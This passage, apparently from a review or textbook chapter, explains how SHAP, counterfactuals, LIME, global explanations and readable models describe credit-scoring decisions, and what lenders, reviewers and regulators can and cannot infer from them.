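SHAP ranks the missed payment above the short history, by 6 points to 4. This does not contradict the counterfactual, because SHAP divides up a difference between scores, while a counterfactual depends on which side of the cutoff the new score falls. If the cutoff were 7%, removing the short history would no longer be enough to change the decision, but the SHAP values would stay the same.

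With numerical inputs, which change counts as the smallest depends on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With an unscaled measure of distance, the answer for a student whose grade average was 3.7 included changing it to −1.6. They then divided each change by how much that input typically varies and added up the results, a measure that favours changing only a few inputs. For the same student, only the exam score now changed, from 48 to 32.4.

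A counterfactual gives the loan officer a short list of records to verify, here the missed payment and the age of the oldest account. Wachter and colleagues consider such targeted checks an important use of the method. They recommend giving several different counterfactuals, since a single one might involve only a correct fact that the person can't change.

A model may depend on a fact that the explanation doesn't mention. In the law school test, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. The same model scored the white students, but their counterfactuals left race unchanged.

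Treating a counterfactual as advice is riskier. The method changes some entries in a record and holds the others fixed, and Wachter and colleagues deliberately do not model how the entries affect one another in reality. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes an applicant who needs a higher income. Changing jobs may raise their income, but it also resets their length of employment, which the model may count against them. Waiting for a raise increases both income and length of employment.

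The loan applicant can only wait, which both lengthens the credit history and moves the missed payment further into the past. By then the lender may have a new model. The usual kind of counterfactual also guarantees a different decision only for the exact value it names. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish it from a stronger kind, which identifies a fact that would change the decision if it had any other value. They find that nearly all existing software produces the weaker kind.

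### How a lender turns the numbers into reasons

Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, usually as a short list of standard phrases called reason codes. According to the official commentary quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the list must cover only factors the lender actually scored and must include every principal reason. In practice, lenders give no more than about four reasons.

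To make the list, a lender can choose a comparison, calculate the SHAP values, combine inputs that measure nearly the same thing, and rank those that counted against the applicant. It then attaches a standard phrase to each of the top few. If the comparison is someone with neither problem, the 14% applicant would get "recent missed payment" first and "short credit history" second.

Nair and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated credit card data and a neural network that refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. They divide the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default, because credit models usually work on that scale. For the invented lender, using log-odds would only change the missed payment's share of the gap from 60% to 61%. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 29%, compared with 1.6% for the reference applicant. The age of the applicant's oldest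 credit product accounted for about 59% of the gap, and two counts of recent credit inquiries for another 36%. The resulting reasons are credit age and number of inquiries.

The lender combines inputs because overlapping ones can otherwise fill most of the list. For the second applicant, with a risk of 86%, three measures of late payment would have taken three of the top four places. Treated as one factor, late payment accounted for 76% of the gap and credit age for 30%. The total exceeds 100% because other facts counted in the applicant's favour.

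The choice of comparison matters more. Barocas and colleagues quote official guidance suggesting that a lender look for the factors on which the applicant did worst relative to either people who only just passed or all applicants. For the invented lender, the people who only just pass are those with a missed payment and no other problem, who score 8%.

| Comparison | Its score | Short history | Missed payment |
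|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with neither problem | 4% | 4 points | 6 points |
| Average of all applicants | 5.64% | 3.08 points | 5.28 points |
| Applicant who only just passed | 8% | 6 points | 0 points |

In the last row, the explanation omits the missed payment because the person who passed has one too. A notice based on that row would give "short credit history" as the only reason. That would be hard to defend as a full list of principal reasons, since the applicant would have scored 6% without the missed payment.

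Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in a much more realistic simulation. They compared refused applicants first with a random sample of people who had only just passed, and then with the people who had only just passed and had the most similar records. The leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. Using the true risks instead of the model's estimates changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison mattered far more than errors in the model.

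In Sudjianto and Burakov's most extreme case, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with a random sample, whose average credit use was also 53%, late payment was by far the leading reason for the decision. When the applicant was compared with a similar group, credit use became the leading reason, because everyone in that group had paid late at some point but used only 27% of their credit on average. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the SHAP values correctly divide the gap between the applicant and the comparison group both times, but cannot show which comparison is appropriate. Someone at the lender has to choose the comparison, preferably before seeing which reasons it produces.

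Choosing a standard phrase for each factor also takes judgment. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a person's credit limit, balance and percentage of credit used as one factor, because changing one without the others would create an impossible record. The SHAP value for that factor doesn't show whether the notice should mention a high balance or a low limit.

The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of their credit history counted against them when they were compared with the random sample. The simulation deliberately included an interaction that made newer histories safer for people who used a lot of their credit. "Length of credit history" would have been a true but baffling reason. Nair and colleagues would avoid such results by building the model so that a longer history can never raise the predicted risk.

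A ranked list also cannot show that the applicant was refused only because both problems were present, but the two counterfactuals would. However, Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals can leave out facts that counted heavily against someone, because they describe the easiest changes that would lead to approval. The loan officer would therefore need both the list and the counterfactuals for this applicant.

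## When does a local explanation tell the reviewer something true?

The loan officer now has a ranked list of reasons for the refusal and two counterfactuals. With a real model, the officer can't check these against a readable rule and has to work out what follows from them. An applicant who learns that an income of $50,000 would have led to approval will assume that $51,000 would too, but the counterfactual is guaranteed to hold only for an income of exactly $50,000.

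### Ruling out models

Günther and colleagues propose a test of whether an explanation adds any information to the score. It starts from what the officer already knows about the kind of model, for example that it is a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits. Many trees would give this applicant the same score, but only some of them would also produce the same explanation. If the explanation adds information, the trees that produce it should vary less in how they score other people than all the trees that give this applicant the same score.

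To compare the two groups of models, draw a random sample of other records and list every combination of outputs that each group could give. The explanation is informative if

P(outputs possible after the explanation ⊊ outputs possible before it) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the first list is part of the second and shorter than it. There must therefore be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a combination that the score alone left open. This condition is easy to meet, since it is enough to settle how the model treats even a tiny group of near-identical applicants. An explanation that merely repeats the score does not meet it, although it is perfectly faithful.

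Suppose the lender adds income to its model and refuses someone who earns $40,000. The software finds that the model would approve the same person at $50,000. If the officer knows only that the model is a decision tree, she can't infer what it would decide at $51,000. A tree that approves every income above $45,000 fits this counterfactual, and so does one that approves only incomes between $49,999 and $50,001. For any 1,000 other applicants, none of whom earns exactly $50,000, the counterfactual rules out no set of decisions that a tree could otherwise have made.

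The same counterfactual is useful to an officer who knows more about the model. If the tree splits on income only once, then among people whose other facts match the applicant's, it must approve everyone above $50,000 and refuse everyone below $40,000. Or suppose the software also reports a score of 8% at $50,000, and the lender can guarantee that the score never changes by more than 1 percentage point per $1,000 of income. Then the score can't exceed the 10% cutoff anywhere between $48,000 and $52,000.

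### What each method needs

Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation. One is the gradient, which measures how steeply the score rises or falls with each input at the applicant's record. LIME computes a closely related quantity.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The slope can change only gradually |
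| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with no exceptions | – | Always, for decision trees |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the score can change only so fast and the software reports it at the counterfactual |
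| Nearest possible counterfactual | – | Always, for trees and continuous functions |

The gradient fails because the score can have small ripples. A score might follow a straight line to within a hundredth of a percentage point across all incomes, yet slope the wrong way at $40,000 because of a ripple there. The ripple changes no one's decision, but it can give the gradient almost any value. Limiting how steep the slope can be doesn't solve this, because the slope could still change direction from one dollar to the next.

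SHAP tests more of the model, since it mixes the applicant's values with other people's. But apart from the average score, the SHAP values depend only on records that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If every input is finely measured, like income to the cent, nobody else in a sample is likely to share one. A deep tree can therefore give the records that share a value whatever scores produce the SHAP values, and score everyone else differently. Even in a model without interactions, where SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly, the officer learns how much an income of $40,000 contributed but not how much $41,000 would.

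The nearest counterfactual and the anchor without exceptions succeed because they describe a whole region. The nearest counterfactual, for example, shows that every closer record gets the same outcome as the applicant. Most software can't guarantee this, because its search may miss the nearest counterfactual. If the anchors don't overlap, collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

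### How much the negative results prove

Günther and colleagues prove their results for tables of data and leave text and language models to later work. Their proofs also assume that inputs vary continuously. Many facts in a credit file, such as the number of missed payments, take only a few values that thousands of applicants share, so the argument about exact values does not directly apply to them.

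The more serious limitation is that the test counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 95%, so about 950 of every 1,000 people it covers get the same outcome as the applicant. The test still classes this anchor as uninformative for deep trees, because the exceptions could include every person in the officer's sample. That is extremely unlikely if the sample is random. An officer who uses the anchor to predict outcomes for the people it covers will usually be right.

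Günther and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that future work could rule out models with high probability instead. They allow that uninformative explanations can still be useful to a developer looking for bugs, who loses little by following up a false lead. They are concerned about high-stakes decisions, where someone may rely on the explanation without checking it. For those decisions, they treat informativeness as a minimum requirement and leave open how much information would be enough.

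### When a positive share points the wrong way

A loan officer may have a narrower question, such as whether the applicant's risk would fall if they used less of their credit limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a wide range of models, using SHAP values to answer such a question can be no better than guessing.

Suppose a model predicts risk from one input, the percentage of available credit in use. The applicant uses 50% and scores 12%, and the comparison is someone who uses none and scores 4%, so the SHAP value is 8 points. If the score rises steadily between the two, cutting credit use to 45% lowers it to 11.2%. If the score instead climbs to 16% at 40% use and then falls steadily to 12% at 50%, the same cut raises it to 14%. The SHAP value is 8 points in both cases because it depends on the scores at the two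 end points, not on whether the curve is rising or falling at the applicant's record.

The theorem treats the officer's question as a test between two possible behaviours, such as a rising score and a falling one. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the first when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the second. For any rule that relies on the SHAP value alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

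A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 50% for each. A rule that always recognises a rising score must, in some cases, always mistake a falling score for a rising one.

Several conditions have to hold. The method's shares must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison, and when inputs don't interact, each input's share must reflect only its own effect. SHAP and the related method integrated gradients meet both requirements. The comparison must include records outside the range the officer is asking about. The model must also be able to behave differently near the applicant than it does farther away, which most neural networks can. In a linear model, where every input has a constant effect, the methods get the direction of each effect right.

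Like the previous results, the theorem concerns the worst case, since the rule has to work for every model of the given kind. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined averages. In one family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the SHAP value was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals, and tested 20 records per network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned fairly simple patterns on those datasets, which would make behaviour near a record easier to predict.

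### When methods give different reasons

Developers often run several methods on the same case and get conflicting lists. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) studied how often this happens and interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom had encountered the problem in their everyday work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, with the developer setting how much. This would give the loan officer more consistent explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

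Some disagreement between explanations is unavoidable when inputs overlap. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. The argument relies on model multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models can use the inputs differently. Suppose that credit card balance and percentage of credit used carry nearly the same information. One accurate model may rely more on the balance, and an equally accurate one more on the percentage. If retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking has to change, so a ranking that stays fixed is wrong about one of them. The lender can avoid this conflict by giving up completeness and not ranking the two inputs against each other, for instance by reporting them as one factor.

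### Who chooses the explanation

Correlated inputs also make explanations easier to manipulate. Suppose that at one lender, all recent immigrants have short credit histories and nobody else does. People with neither characteristic score 4%, and people with both score 14%. No real applicant has just one, but SHAP also uses the model's scores for those two combinations. The lender can set those two scores to anything, changing the explanations without changing any real decision.

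| Version of the model | Short history only (never occurs) | Recent immigrant only (never occurs) | SHAP share: short history | SHAP share: recent immigrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 4% | 10 points | 0 points |
| B | 4% | 14% | 0 points | 10 points |

Both versions treat every real applicant identically, but a lender that wanted to avoid questions about discrimination would prefer version A. Günther and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for two inputs that always have the same value. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can deliberately build a model whose explanations look harmless under both methods.

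A lender may be able to get the explanations it wants without tampering with the model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers cases where the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. The lender wants an accurate model and explanations that no applicant can successfully challenge. Because there is no single correct explanation, the lender can choose whichever method, settings and comparison suit it. The applicant receives one explanation and can't tell whether the lender tried others first. The loan officer may be in the same position if another department or an outside vendor supplies the software.

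### Tests on real credit data

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested explanation tools with the US nonprofit FinRegLab. They used nationwide US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and randomly sampled 3,000 people whom one of their models would refuse at a cutoff of 10% predicted risk. Technology companies and the research team ran their tools on the same models and named four inputs behind each refusal.

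Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess devised two indirect tests. The first looks for other applicants who closely match the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs really drove the decision, the model should refuse the lookalikes too. The second changes the four inputs in the applicant's favour and measures how far the predicted risk falls. For comparison, they ran both tests on four inputs picked at random. These were the average results for the complex models, which used hundreds of inputs:

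| Source of the four inputs | Lookalikes the model approved | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants who then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest values against the applicant | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The first test measures something close to what Günther and colleagues ask for, but on average instead of with certainty. The four SHAP inputs predicted well how the model would treat other people, while LIME was barely better than chance. The setup also mattered. Some tools ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values, whether they counted for or against the applicant. For one of these tools, the model approved 24% of the lookalikes, probably because such a list can include facts that helped the applicant.

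The gap was smaller for a logistic regression, a simpler and more traditional credit model, which approved 9% of the SHAP lookalikes and 18% of the LIME ones. On the second test, LIME did better than SHAP, lowering the predicted risk by 12 points compared with 7. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME's straight-line approximation suits this kind of model.

Even good tools often named different inputs. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, and two LIME tools shared only 0.3. When Blattner and Spiess grouped inputs that described similar things, such as different measures of late payment, the overlap rose to about 2.3 for the SHAP tools and 1.5 for the LIME tools. Part of that rise occurred because broader categories make matches more likely. Still, much of the difference between the SHAP tools seems to have been in which of several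 related inputs they named.

These results are encouraging for lenders that choose their tools carefully, but they don't settle whether the explanation in a given case is right. Some tools beat others and beat chance in the tests, but that doesn't prove they found the most important inputs. The data provider hid the names of some inputs, so the study could not test the standard phrases that applicants receive. Many of the refused applicants had risks far above the cutoff, where lookalikes are likely to be refused anyway. The tools might do worse on an applicant with an 11% risk, for whom a small difference can change the outcome.

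FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions among banks, treats choosing, setting up and validating explanation tools as part of managing a model's risks. A lender following this approach would test its explanations as well as its predictions.

### Checking a particular model

The FinRegLab results support a common reply to the impossibility theorems, which is that real credit models behave far more smoothly than the worst cases in the proofs. A lender has no reason to approve only incomes within a dollar of $50,000, and training on thousands of borrowers is unlikely to produce such a rule by accident. Many lenders also constrain their models, for example so that a higher income never raises the predicted risk. With that constraint, an applicant approved at $50,000 would also be approved at $51,000 if nothing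 else changed.

The reply is plausible, but whether it holds depends on the model. Every real decision tree has limited depth, but the limit helps only if it is low. A tree with K layers of splits can sort people into as many as 2^K groups, and the proof that SHAP is informative uses a sample with more records than that, which means more than 8 for three layers and more than a million for twenty. Many credit models add up hundreds of small trees, and the total can be as complicated as one very deep tree. Combining a hundred three-layer trees into one could take up to 300 layers.

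The most direct check is to run the model on more records. For a single input, Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the chance of detecting that the score responds to it:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in the score that matters, δ is how far the input can move, L is the fastest rate at which the score can change, and n is the number of records tested. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five records give a 92% chance. If ten inputs can all change together, a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 records. The number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this works for a specific question about a few facts but not for exploring an entire credit file.

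The formula also requires the developer to know L. A model made of decision trees has no such limit, because its score jumps at each split. Its developer can instead list every income at which the model splits and test one value between each neighbouring pair. With the other inputs fixed, this shows exactly how the score changes with income.

For the applicant who could have been approved at $50,000, the lender could run this check on incomes from $40,000 to $60,000 and show the officer where the outcome changes. It could also repeat the lookalike test on its own model, using only refused applicants close to the cutoff. If the model approves many of their lookalikes, the officer shouldn't treat the listed reasons as a full account of borderline refusals.

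### Grounds for contesting a refusal

An applicant who contests a refusal has to show that the decision should change, and an accurate description of the model isn't enough for that. Freiesleben and colleagues examine whether applicants can do this by combining explanations with common sense. For instance, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improved someone's chance of approval. That seems backwards, so the applicant could reasonably suspect a mistake.

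Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the applicant's common sense is right, this conflict shows only that the model's estimate is wrong for some record nearby. It may still be right about the applicant. Likewise, when a counterfactual reveals that the model treats two very similar people differently, or an anchor gives a reason for refusal that contradicts a sound rule for approval, the model makes a wrong decision about someone similar, but not necessarily about the applicant. Common sense can also mislead. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the adult can legally take out the loan.

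Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards. One is proof of a factual error. If the applicant who scored 14% proves that the missed payment never happened, the model gives a score of 6%, and the lender can't reject that result without doubting its own model. To make such errors easier to find, they recommend showing applicants the data used about them and letting them try a limited number of alternative values in the model.

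A second kind is disagreement among equally good models. For an applicant with a conflict ratio of 0.44, a model picked at random has at least a 44% chance of being wrong about what the recorded facts warrant, whichever answer is correct. This is a strong reason to look at the case again, but a weaker reason than a proven error to reverse the decision, because most of the models still favour refusal.

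The third is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues show that under ideal conditions, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade someone that the contract lowers their risk enough, and the outcome may depend on negotiation.

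Explanations alone don't provide any of these grounds, but they can help people find them. If a counterfactual includes the missed payment, the reviewer knows to check that record, even if the counterfactual shows nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

The applicant can also contest how the officer used the score. Huang and Grote point out that when a person makes the final decision, those affected need to understand how the decision-maker used the model's recommendation. SHAP values and counterfactuals describe only the score, so they can't show whether the officer checked the missed payment, considered the new job or simply accepted the 14%.

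## What do global explanations and readable models add?

A loan officer who knows why one applicant scored 14% may still want to know how the model treats everyone else. Global explanations describe the model's behaviour across all applicants. Engineers most often produce them with permutation importance, partial dependence and surrogate models. A reader can work out all three by hand for the invented lender.

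As before, 30% of applicants have a short credit history, 20% have a recent missed payment, and neither problem makes the other more likely. The lender gains $100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $900 on each default.

| Record | Applicants per 1,000 | Predicted risk | Average result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 560 | 4% | +$60 |
| Short credit history only | 240 | 6% | +$40 |
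| Recent missed payment only | 140 | 8% | +$20 |
| Both | 60 | 14% | −$40 |

The lender refuses only the last group and earns $46,000 on the rest.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when it loses the use of one input:

importance = performance on the real records − performance after shuffling that input

To shuffle an input, an engineer takes one column of the data, such as the record of missed payments, and randomly reassigns its values among the applicants, leaving the other columns unchanged. Developers usually measure performance by accuracy, but profit works just as well.

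After the missed payment column is shuffled, the lender still refuses about 60 people. But 48 of them have only a short credit history, and 48 people with both a short history and a missed payment get loans. This costs $3,840. Shuffling the credit history column instead costs $2,520, so the missed payment ranks as the more important input.

Overlapping inputs can reverse this ranking. Suppose the lender stores the missed payment twice, once from its own records and once from a credit bureau, and the model gives each copy half the weight. Every score and decision stays the same, but shuffling one copy now costs only $1,920, because the other copy still has half the weight. The short history therefore moves to the top of the list. Shuffling both copies together restores the $3,840, but the engineer has to know that they record the same missed payment.

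The measure is also of little help with unusual cases. If one applicant in 10,000 has a fraud marker and the model always refuses such people, shuffling the marker barely affects performance. An officer who saw the marker at the bottom of the list might not guess that it was the reason for an applicant's refusal.

### Partial dependence

Partial dependence shows how the average score changes with an input. The software sets that input to the same value v for all n applicants, leaves their other facts alone, and averages the scores:

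PD(v) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ f(v, other facts of applicant i)

The lender's average score would be 7.6% if every applicant had a short history and 4.8% if none did, so a short history raises predicted risk by 2.8 points on average. The same calculation for a missed payment gives 9.8% and 4.6%, a difference of 5.2 points.

A short history adds 2 points to the score for the 80% of applicants without a missed payment and 6 points for the 20% with one, including the refused applicant. The average is 2.8 points, but no applicant's score changes by that amount.

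| Measure | Short history | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect across all applicants | 2.8 points | 5.2 points |
| This applicant's SHAP share, compared with someone with neither problem | 4 points | 6 points |
| Fall in this applicant's score without the problem | 6 points | 8 points |

With a longer history, this applicant would have scored 8%, and the lender would have approved the loan. An officer who relied on the average effect might instead subtract 2.8 points from 14%, get 11.2%, and conclude that the lender would still have refused.

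It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer a lender's general behavior from one decision. This applicant would have got the loan with a longer credit history, but someone who heard only that might think the lender turns away people with short histories. It actually approves 240 of the 300 such applicants.

Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a recent job change adds 3 points for people who took a pay cut and removes 3 points for an equal number who got a raise. The average effect is zero, so the partial dependence chart shows a flat line. Permutation importance would show that the input matters, but not in which direction. Drawing a separate line for each applicant would show both effects.

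Correlated inputs are a problem here too, because the software scores people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with a 24-year credit history. As with SHAP, a lender can alter the chart by changing the scores of such people, without changing any real decision.

### Surrogate models

A global surrogate is a simple model that engineers train to imitate a complicated one. They train it on the complicated model's outputs, not on what borrowers later did. They usually report its fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree.

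High fidelity can be worthless to a reviewer. The rule "approve everyone" agrees with the lender's model on 94% of applicants and is wrong about every refusal. A more sensible surrogate would predict the score with a weighted sum. The best fit across all applicants is

3.76 + 2.8 × (short history) + 5.2 × (missed payment)

where each problem counts as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise. This accounts for 92% of the variation in scores, but its largest error falls on the people the lender refuses. It gives them 11.8% instead of 14%, because it has no term for the interaction.

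The best-known case against surrogates is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a model, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the model. A surrogate may also reach the same outputs in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, the American reoffending tool, and found that race helped to predict them. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all and could instead be using age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" and not explanations.

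### Models that people can read

Rudin's alternative is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin describes a scorecard that adds and subtracts points to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It gives 1 point for having at least two earlier arrests and 1 for being 18 to 24, subtracts 1 for being 40 or older, and has two other items. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, gets 2 points, which means a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record gets 0 points and a risk of 26.9%. A reader can see from the points that the entire difference comes from age.

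A rule list is a series of if-then rules that apply in order. Rudin's example, also about rearrest, has three:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

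share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Generalised additive models are more flexible. They give each input its own curve, and many also include terms for pairs of inputs:

score = base + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

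According to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), people can follow such models because they can plot and inspect each input's effect separately. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular version. Its software builds the curves from many small corrections, working through the inputs in turn.

The invented lender's model already has this form, with a base of 4, terms of 2 and 4 for the two problems, and a pair term of 4. The full list of terms describes the model for everyone, and the terms that apply to this applicant give the exact local explanation, 4 + 2 + 4 + 4. An exact explanation avoids the approximation errors of LIME and surrogates, but the lender still has to choose a comparison before listing its reasons.

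### Rudin's case for using them

Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should prefer readable models, partly because such models let people combine a score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, judges could see the omission and allow for it. A loan officer who has an applicant's new job contract likewise needs to know whether the score already reflects the job.

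Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with about 5% of forms with five.

Rudin proposes banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would be. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computing, expertise and analyst time, but considers this preferable to a flawed decision.

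### What readability costs in accuracy

The proposal depends on Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a "myth". The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as credit files. Rudin's three-rule list performs about as well as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by using readable results to find and fix errors in the data.

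Early comparisons supported this. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tested nine kinds of additive model and two unrestricted ones on ten datasets, and the additive models generally had an equal or better AUC. For a lender, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so random guessing scores 0.5.

On credit data, the EBM still seems to predict almost as well as less readable models. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that predict from tables, includes records of 30,000 credit card customers. The EBM's AUC for predicting default was 0.783, compared with 0.785 for XGBoost, a popular model made of many decision trees, and 0.788 for the best models. A plain linear model reached only 0.745, so a lender that insisted on the simplest kind of readable model would lose far more predictive power.

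Across many subjects, the gap has widened since Rudin wrote. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a November 2026 ranking of 99 methods on TabArena's 51 datasets. The top methods are models that developers pretrain on many tables before applying them to a new one. The ranking uses a rating like the one in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on one of these pretrained models.

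| Model | Readable? | Rating | How much lower the best method's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | No | 1,859 | 8% |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 35% |

These ratings imply that XGBoost beats the EBM on about two datasets in three, and that TabPFN-3.5 beats the EBM on about 98%. The claim that readable models generally match the best alternatives on tabular data is no longer plausible. But the gap in performance varies widely between datasets. In the 2025 results, the EBM's typical error in predicting the noise from an aircraft wing section was 76% larger than an earlier TabPFN's. On the credit card data, the best models' shortfall from a perfect AUC was only about 2% smaller than the EBM's.

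Additive models may have an advantage when new cases differ from old ones, as when a lender enters a new market. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model with pair terms that ranked in the top third of more than 30 models across 300 datasets. For 40 datasets, they also left whole regions of the data out of training and tested the models on those regions. Their model's performance fell less than that of LightGBM, another tree-based model. Those 40 datasets involved predicting quantities, not yes-or-no outcomes such as default.

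A lender can't easily tell in advance which readable model will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The EBM had a slight lead on yes-or-no predictions, but most of the other methods' results overlapped, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. The lender would have to try several, along with an unreadable model, to find out how much accuracy it would lose on its own applicants by using a readable one. Rudin's weaker proposal would also require it to publish that figure.

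### Where readable models still fail a reviewer

A model can have a readable form but too many parts for anyone to read. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their model did worse without pair terms, so they included every possible pair. With hundreds of inputs, that would mean tens of thousands of pair terms. Even a short list may not help if the terms are erratic. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that the pair terms EBMs learn often fluctuate so sharply that practitioners can't check them against what they know about the subject. Koike therefore forces every pair term into one smooth shape. The resulting model is nearly as accurate as other models with pair terms, but a lender that wants fewer terms to inspect still has to give up some accuracy.

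The inputs can be obscure too. An officer can read "ratio of recent to average card use above 1.3: add 2 points" without knowing why the ratio should matter. *FlagGAM* (2026), which describes a model built from such rules, warns that the rules may reflect bias or how the data was collected, and warns against treating them as causes without checking.

A readable model also doesn't show what its inputs stand for. A 1928 scorecard for predicting parole violations openly gave people points for being a "recent immigrant". A modern lender would not do that, but the points its scorecard gives for a short credit history might have much the same effect. To find out, someone has to compare the scores with immigration data, which the scorecard doesn't contain.

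Readers may also understand a rule fully and still object to it. Rudin's three-rule list predicts that every 19-year-old man will be arrested, including those with no earlier offences. Because the list is readable, a defence lawyer can see this immediately and challenge it.

### What a validation file supports

For 15 years, American banks followed the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 letter when they checked their models. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026 with revised guidance, also known as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and withdrew its 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models at the same time.

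The new text of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the main elements of validation. Validators still review a model's conceptual soundness (its design and assumptions). If the theory is hard to evaluate, they may use "interpretability measures" instead, which could include partial dependence charts or SHAP values. The review then has the weaknesses of those methods. If outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with real results, shows errors beyond the bank's own limits, the bank may need to change the model.

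The regulators also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to be objective, and the influence to get the model changed. A loan officer who doubts one score rarely has all three.

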